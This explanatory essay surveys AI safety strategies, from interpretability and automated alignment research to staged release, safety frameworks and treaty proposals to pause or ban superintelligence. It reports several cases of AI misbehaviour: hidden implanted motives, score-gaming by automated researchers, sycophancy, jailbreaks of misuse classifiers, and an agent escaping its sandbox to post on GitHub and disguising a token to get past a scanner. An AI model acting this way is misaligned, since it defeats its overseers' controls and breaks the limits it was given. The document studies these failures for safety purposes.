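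*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.

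### Reading a model's internal workings

Developers would depend less on a model's answers if they could see how it produced them. A neural network turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded (*AuditBench*, 2026).

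In such games, interpretability tools had helped by leading auditors to the training data behind a model's odd behaviour. In a real case, that data might be very rare or might not exist. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that doesn't need it. The tool uses three copies of a model:

1. One copy reads a text, and researchers record its activations.
2. A second copy turns an activation into an explanation in plain English.
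3. A third copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. An explanation that allows such a close reconstruction presumably captures much of the information in the original activation.

Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Without seeing the training data, an auditor identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool, and under 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools.

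The explanations can also be wrong, and sometimes refer to phrases that do not appear in the text. Researchers can catch an invented phrase by checking the text, but they cannot check an invented motive this way. The tool takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether success with behaviours researchers have implanted will carry over to those that arise naturally.

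Two leading interpretability teams have adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

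Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence on individual neurons, which many of his colleagues think make little sense because networks mix unrelated concepts together. In the last layer of one well-known image model, researchers could understand almost no neurons, but after ordinary improvements to the design they could understand at least 99 per cent. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing what a whole network will do.

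### Using AI to do alignment research

If people can't solve alignment quickly enough, AI might help. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents this as a way for safety research to keep up as AI speeds up the rest of AI development.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small open-weight models. For each problem, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results for up to 48 hours. The copies could not copy a stronger model's answers, and any method that significantly damaged general abilities failed the evaluation. The best methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, including on tests that Claude had not seen,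 and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because Claude could test and improve about 150 methods, while each person submitted a proposal without seeing any results. But the comparison shows that AI can search for methods cheaply, since each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour and the researchers received $150.

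A smaller experiment is closer to what the companies hope to do. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose its solution, so the 65 per cent score may overstate how well that solution would work elsewhere.

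The main limit is that all this work depended on a good test. Nobody has one for a failure researchers have not yet imagined, or for whether a superhuman system's plan is sound. Where people have to judge alignment research by eye, they could miss an automated researcher's mistakes. An automated researcher might also cheat. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly when Claude resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that Claude was not trying hard to avoid detection.

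### The case for optimism

Dario Amodei has long argued that people can influence how AI develops even if they can't prevent it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He applies this to risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

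He also thinks time for safety research is much more valuable now than it was a few years ago. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that in 2023 models could not deceive people much or act coherently in the world, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can investigate, which makes them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

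The methods above support part of this. Anthropic found a serious fault in Claude 4, traced it to a gap in the training and greatly reduced it within a few model releases. But a risk that depends on people's choices can still be high if nobody knows which choices would make it low, or nobody is willing to make them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careful developers can handle most of the problems with current systems. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that care will also be enough for much stronger systems.

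### Whether the methods will work on stronger systems

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineering will not solve the safety problem. A model's motives come from training, and they may match what its developers want only under training conditions. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Nobody could have discovered this preference by watching early humans, who had no way to act on it. Similarly, a system too weak to escape human control can't show what it would do if it were strong enough to escape. They add that people may get only one try at making such a system safe.

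Both sides can cite the history of Claude 4. Chat-based training worked until models began to act on their own, and then it failed, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict when a system gains new options. But the failure appeared in a simulation and did no harm, and developers then found methods that generalised better. The two sides disagree about whether the next such failure will also appear in a test, while developers can still correct it.

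Optimists can reply that if each generation of AI helps to align a slightly stronger one, as Sonnet 5 did, methods only have to keep working across a small increase in capability each time. This requires every step to work, or at least every failure to be detected. If each of twenty steps had a 3 per cent chance of passing on a serious undetected flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 46 per cent. Better audits could lower that figure, while a model that recognised the audits and behaved well only during them could raise it.

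### How many years alignment needs

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development, far more than a year or two (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). He and his colleagues doubt that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the time they think is necessary, so they conclude that a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei mentions such coordination, but Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough.

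Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. Amodei claims that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland asks how long it would take to make the risk very small. Cutting the risk from 40 per cent to 10 would reduce it greatly without making it very small. But Amodei also thinks very small risks are achievable. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China.

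Much depends on how far AI can speed up alignment research. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether the problem needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, where each step depends on the one before and adding researchers can't save much time. It also asks whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of ten years or more.

Suppose alignment would take 20 more years at the present pace, and AI can do part of the work ten times as fast. If AI can speed up 95 per cent of the work, the research takes about three years (1.9 for that part and 1 for the rest). If it can speed up only 75 per cent, the research takes six and a half years (1.5 for that part and 5 for the rest), and the total cannot fall below five however fast AI becomes. Chen and colleagues show that AI can speed up the search for better training methods where good tests exist. Their results provide little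 evidence about conceptual work, such as deciding what would make a good test of a superhuman system.

Nobody knows whether the 20 years in this example should be two or 50. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which makes any schedule hard to defend. For comparison, Anthropic has so far delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Safety work and the race

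Some critics think alignment research brings dangerous AI closer because it makes AI more useful. RLHF is the usual example. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. It then used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and competition into AI. Automated alignment research could have a similar effect, since an AI that can improve another model's honesty can probably learn to improve that model's abilities too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers can get feedback on capability more easily.

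Defenders argue that companies will readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products. Companies would probably adopt a method that made models safer but much less useful only if the law required it. Critics can accept this and still object that the research leaves less time to solve the remaining problems. This objection applies less to an audit that reveals a hidden motive than to training that makes a model follow instructions better, because the audit does less to help a company sell a more powerful model.

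There is a similar argument about Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, other companies can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to attract staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

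This mechanism probably works best for practices that are a small burden compared with the value of a good researcher. A company has much less reason to copy one that would delay its best model by a year. The effect on the whole industry is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

Amodei says that a leading company has more influence over the others, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence the others without leading. Amodei answers doubts about the strategy by saying that Anthropic has often given up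 revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has sometimes done so and sometimes not.

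## The view that stronger models should be released in stages

A company can't test everything that millions of users will try, however long it spends testing a model. Supporters of staged release want companies to give access in steps, by model size, user group or capability, and to check for problems before each new step. Iterative deployment is the broader strategy of releasing increasingly strong models so that developers and society learn from each one. People who favour these strategies usually accept that superhuman AI would be dangerous by default, but they doubt that laboratory work alone can make it safe.

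### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to learn from each size before deciding whether to release the next. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

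OpenAI spent the nine months on research. Cornell University studied how easily the model's disinformation fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. OpenAI's staff watched online forums, where they found some talk of misuse, little technical skill and no large-scale abuse. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted most of the talk. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and other skilled attackers are much harder to observe than people on forums.

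Other people could also copy the model. Students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could not work once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions. The delay gave people time to prepare. Since nobody found serious misuse, the episode can't show whether the caution worked or was unnecessary.

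### How OpenAI's reasoning changed

In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied similar reasoning to AGI. The company wanted more than one chance to get AGI right, so it planned to deploy weaker systems first and learn from them. This would also let people and governments adapt while the stakes were low. OpenAI said that if the balance between benefit and danger shifted, it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

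The essay did not say what would count as such a shift. In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the essay to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) is more confident about release. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" as a kind of rehearsal. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, it argues, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety.

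Miles Brundage, the second author of the GPT-2 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to this new account of the company's history. He replied that the GPT-2 release was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The 2019 report supports him, since it describes using each size to inform decisions about the next. Brundage also thought the new account inclined OpenAI to release a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI's post allows that some models may be too risky to release widely. It suggests limiting these to trusted users, or releasing only tools that the AI has developed. It does not specify how much evidence of danger would be enough, or who would have to provide it.

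### What the argument assumes

Supporters first argue that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and that a small first stage can find many of them with much less harm than a full release. For example, a thousand tests will probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. A small release that produces 20,000 conversations has about an 86 per cent chance of revealing it, and causes two failures on average. A public release with a million conversations a day would cause about 100 failures on the first day.

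Staged release works only if the first users resemble later ones and somebody recognises failures when they occur. Trusted partners given early access are unlikely to attempt the crimes that other users will. They may also miss a fault that looks like good work, or one that appears only after many organisations depend on the system.

Gradual release is also supposed to give society time to adapt. This requires capabilities to grow in fairly small steps and institutions to respond between them. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, models released every few months give it little time to adapt. The steps can also be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from the public, describes a bigger jump in capabilities than most of the company's earlier releases brought.

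Supporters add that people can learn from small failures without suffering much harm. This holds only if small failures come before large ones and the lessons apply to stronger models. Yudkowsky denies the first condition because he thinks humanity may not recover from the first large failure. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Finally, releasing products brings in money for safety research. But the same money pays for more capable models, so the argument holds only if safety gains more than capability does. OpenAI accepted this in 2023, when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. Outsiders have no agreed way to measure that ratio.

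### Building in private

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, left to found Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which originally planned to skip these steps and take a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no products along the way. The company has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The Decoder reports his argument that SSI can manage with less computing power than its rivals have because it uses none to serve customers. SSI also has no product launches to rush.

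SSI's plan requires a small group to find the important faults by itself before anyone else builds something equally powerful. It also requires investors to wait. The history of aviation gives reason to doubt that a small group can do this, because investigators made flying safer by studying crashes that designers had failed to foresee. A supporter of SSI could answer that people can't learn from an AI accident if it kills everyone.

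In the 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever moved towards gradual release. Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that even with a straight shot "you would still do a gradual release". The Decoder gives a political reason for this shift, which is that people may need to see how powerful AI is before they will regulate it. The remaining disagreement is about how capable a system should be when the first outsiders use it.

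### Degrees of access

Solaiman returned to the subject in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which arranges release methods from fully closed to fully open. A company can keep a model to itself, let people use it through a website, or let programmers build it into their own products. It can also publish the weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download and run. The most open option is to publish the training data and code as well. Each step toward openness lets more people study and adapt the model but leaves the developer with less control over it.

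Publishing the weights is the hardest step to reverse. A company can withdraw a model from its website or add a filter overnight, but it can't recall copies from other people's computers. Staged release therefore depends on keeping the weights secure until the company chooses to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later.

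Staged release also requires someone to choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended audits during staged release and a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview without such a board. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that Anthropic's choice of mostly American organisations put them at a disadvantage.

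### Capability thresholds

Company safety frameworks try to settle in advance when a model needs stronger protection. The usual form is a conditional promise, under which a model that can do some dangerous thing must have certain safeguards before the company goes further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards before release at its "High" level, and during development at its "Critical" level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its thresholds include:

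- significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe;
- significantly helping expert-backed teams to create new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19;
- speeding up AI research so much that two years of progress take one.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed such a line. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says it is hard to be confident about the first threshold. It admits that many models have already passed the second on a very literal reading, because they make weapons experts more productive in general. It plans to reword the policy. Mythos Preview also reached the top of many objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its staff's opinions.

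A company can also change its promises. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this commitment in favour of more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version, from February 2026, still requires Anthropic to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk. That may produce better decisions, since a fixed threshold can be set in the wrong place, but outsiders will find it harder to say that the company has broken its word.

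### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is an example of staged release and the most visible case of a company holding back a model. On 24 February the company gave its staff an early version. They found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. The thresholds in its scaling policy did not require this decision, and hacking was not among the four kinds of risk that the company assessed under the policy.

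Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations, and offers up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

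By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to confirming, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

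A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its new safeguards were robust enough. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen Fable 5 users' requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The classifiers also block attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The earlier statement had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but these were deliberately imprecise. Anthropic said that some harmless requests would trigger them, though more than 95 per cent of sessions would involve no switch to Opus 4.8.

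This is staging by capability, since the public gets most of what the model can do and a small group gets the rest. It depends on the classifiers holding. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule them out, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before people use them widely. (The government also forced the company to withdraw both models for almost three weeks in June.)

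On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A method that Anthropic had considered good enough in June was therefore inadequate for its next models.

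Supporters can fairly point to the pause as a check that worked, because a company with strong commercial reasons to release its models held some back. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, though one morning's trading can't show what a long delay would cost. But Anthropic decided on the pause alone and can end it when it is satisfied with its own classifiers.

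### Faults that real use revealed

OpenAI's withdrawal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is the clearest example of a company correcting a fault after release. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. People complained publicly within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the results of standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that the company had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI promised to add one.

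So releasing the model exposed a fault, and OpenAI could quickly reverse the release. But some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it because the numbers looked good. It could have learned some of this by listening to them. The flattery was also easy for users to see, whereas they would be far less likely to notice a model subtly weakening the code it wrote.

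OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more worrying case. Before any public release, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work by itself for long periods. In one evaluation, the model had to improve a method for training a small language model and post its results only on the company's Slack. The public project's instructions, however, told contributors to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two and disguised the pieces to get past the scanner.

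OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each action might look harmless on its own. When the researchers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

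This is strong evidence that limited use can reveal problems that tests miss, and that developers can learn from them. It also shows that a failure can be irreversible even at an early stage. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but others had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it. The leak was harmless because it contained only a better way to train a small model. OpenAI published its account in July, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face.

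### Danger before release

Staging access for outsiders does little about what a model might do inside the company that made it. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before it was announced. For the first time, Anthropic held an alignment review before wide internal use, but it lasted only 24 hours. The company later found oversights in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and rely too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning. During weeks of internal use, a dangerous model might steal its own weights or sabotage research. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one before the public has learned anything from the first.

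Some of Amodei's November measures add stages inside the company. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a significantly more powerful model help build its successor, though Nolan notes that Anthropic itself will try only 14 days. According to Johnson, evaluators from three outside organisations, including the research group METR, now have much the same access as employees. These evaluators can see problems that the public can't, but 14 days is a short time to find failures that might take weeks of use to appear.

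### Competition

A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, so companies are tempted to shorten their checks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time some testers got to examine a new model from months to days. A year later, in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer describes the model as almost as good as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks.

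OpenAI relied on safeguards that blocked dangerous requests from ordinary users. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, argued that the model might well be safe, but that no company should decide whether it is.

Altman suspected that Anthropic had a commercial motive. He compared its handling of Mythos to announcing that you are about to drop a bomb on people and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. His complaint reflects a real weakness of staged release, which lets a private company decide who is protected first. But Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws, which suggests that the warnings were more than marketing.

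The two companies' practices have since become more alike. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), by September both were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, though neither was stopping.

### The open-weight gap

A company can control access to its own model, but other developers may soon publish one nearly as good. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said its open-weight V4 was 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. In June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

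If one of those companies publishes its model's weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without a classifier and train away its refusals. Anthropic's classifiers will then offer little protection against attackers who use that model. Staged release can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but usually can't prevent it.

The delay helps if defenders use it. If finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix everywhere takes four months, a six-month lead leaves two months to spare, but a three-month lead leaves the last systems exposed for a month. So confirming and fixing flaws, which is slow, may matter more than finding another 10,000. Other dangers have no equivalent of a software update. If a model could help people make a new virus, a few months of restricted access would be enough only if governments used them to improve DNA-order screening, disease surveillance and vaccine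 production, and those improvements usually take years.

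## The view that development should be stopped or slowed

Withholding a finished model does not stop its developer, or anyone else, from training a stronger one. Some people therefore want to restrain development itself, and they make three different demands:

- a ban would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until developers can show that it will be safe, however long that takes;
- a pause would temporarily halt the training of more capable models;
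- pacing would let training continue but deliberately slow the gains in capability, so that safety work can keep up.

Under a ban, developers have to show that they should be allowed to continue, whereas under a pause with a fixed end, critics have to show that the halt should last longer, because training restarts unless someone persuades governments to extend the pause. An indefinite pause is close to a ban in practice.

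### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than its title suggests. They argue that everyone will die if someone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Better techniques and understanding could therefore justify lifting a ban.

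If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a superintelligence that nobody controls would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. No country would therefore gain by winning the race, and no country could protect itself by stopping alone.

Supporters of a ban don't have to share the book's near certainty. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements of the risk. A 10 per cent risk justifies a ban only if less drastic measures would leave much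 of that risk in place. If pacing could cut it to 2 per cent, a ban could remove at most two further percentage points.

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would remain until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement did not explain how to enforce the prohibition.

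### How a treaty could enforce it

Scher and colleagues try to fill that gap with a full draft treaty. (The idea of capping computing power by treaty is older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium, borrowing from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.) The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty measures a training run in floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer performs:

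| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10^23 | Prohibited |

These limits are low enough to stop companies from training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could keep running the models they already had. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computing power instead.

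The treaty would also require each country, within 120 days, to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in facilities that it had declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running at a realistic speed, a hidden cluster of that size could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

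That protection would not last if research continued. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in four years 16 chips could do in about nine days a job that now takes them two years. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. It allows research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

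Inspectors would check compliance in several ways:

- Chips: intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, power consumption and informants. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite hard. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.
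- Use: cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors would show whether a facility was training a new model or only running an old one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could require slow cables. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing.
- People: officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.
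- Suspicious sites: a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres, even against countries that had never signed. A member taking such action would have to announce what would end it and could not annex territory. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberweapon and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents.

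Enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. At first they would be the council's only members, and a surprise inspection would need the agreement of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies. If they found a secret project, the final remedy would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. Under the treaty, members are not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but few governments under attack would feel bound by that clause.

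The draft is also dated, because it lets companies run existing models on the grounds that in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A treaty signed now would probably require checking what millions of copies of a model were working on, which is much harder than measuring a data centre's electricity use.

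The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree on which methods work, when strong controls on misuse exist, and when one globally monitored project is ready to proceed. They admit that governments are not yet willing to sign and propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

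### Pausing first, then negotiating

In November 2026 Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but thought "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary because companies had blocked those rules for years. Under the pause, companies could still sell access to their existing models and train specialised ones, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold.

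The AI Futures Project explains how a pause might lead to a treaty. Lifland sets out the sequence:

1. American companies stop AI research and development as soon as possible, which gains time and shows China that the United States is serious.
2. The United States tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is one of two possible agreements that he names.
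3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, the companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

The third step answers the complaint that a pause amounts to surrender, and it gives China a reason to negotiate. The plan's weak point is timing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and they note that the 1991 START nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If China prolonged the talks, the United States would have to choose between resuming early and giving up its lead. The plan therefore needs at least a preliminary agreement within months, perhaps one in which both countries declare their largest data centres and freeze the biggest training runs.

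### How pacing entered the companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months.

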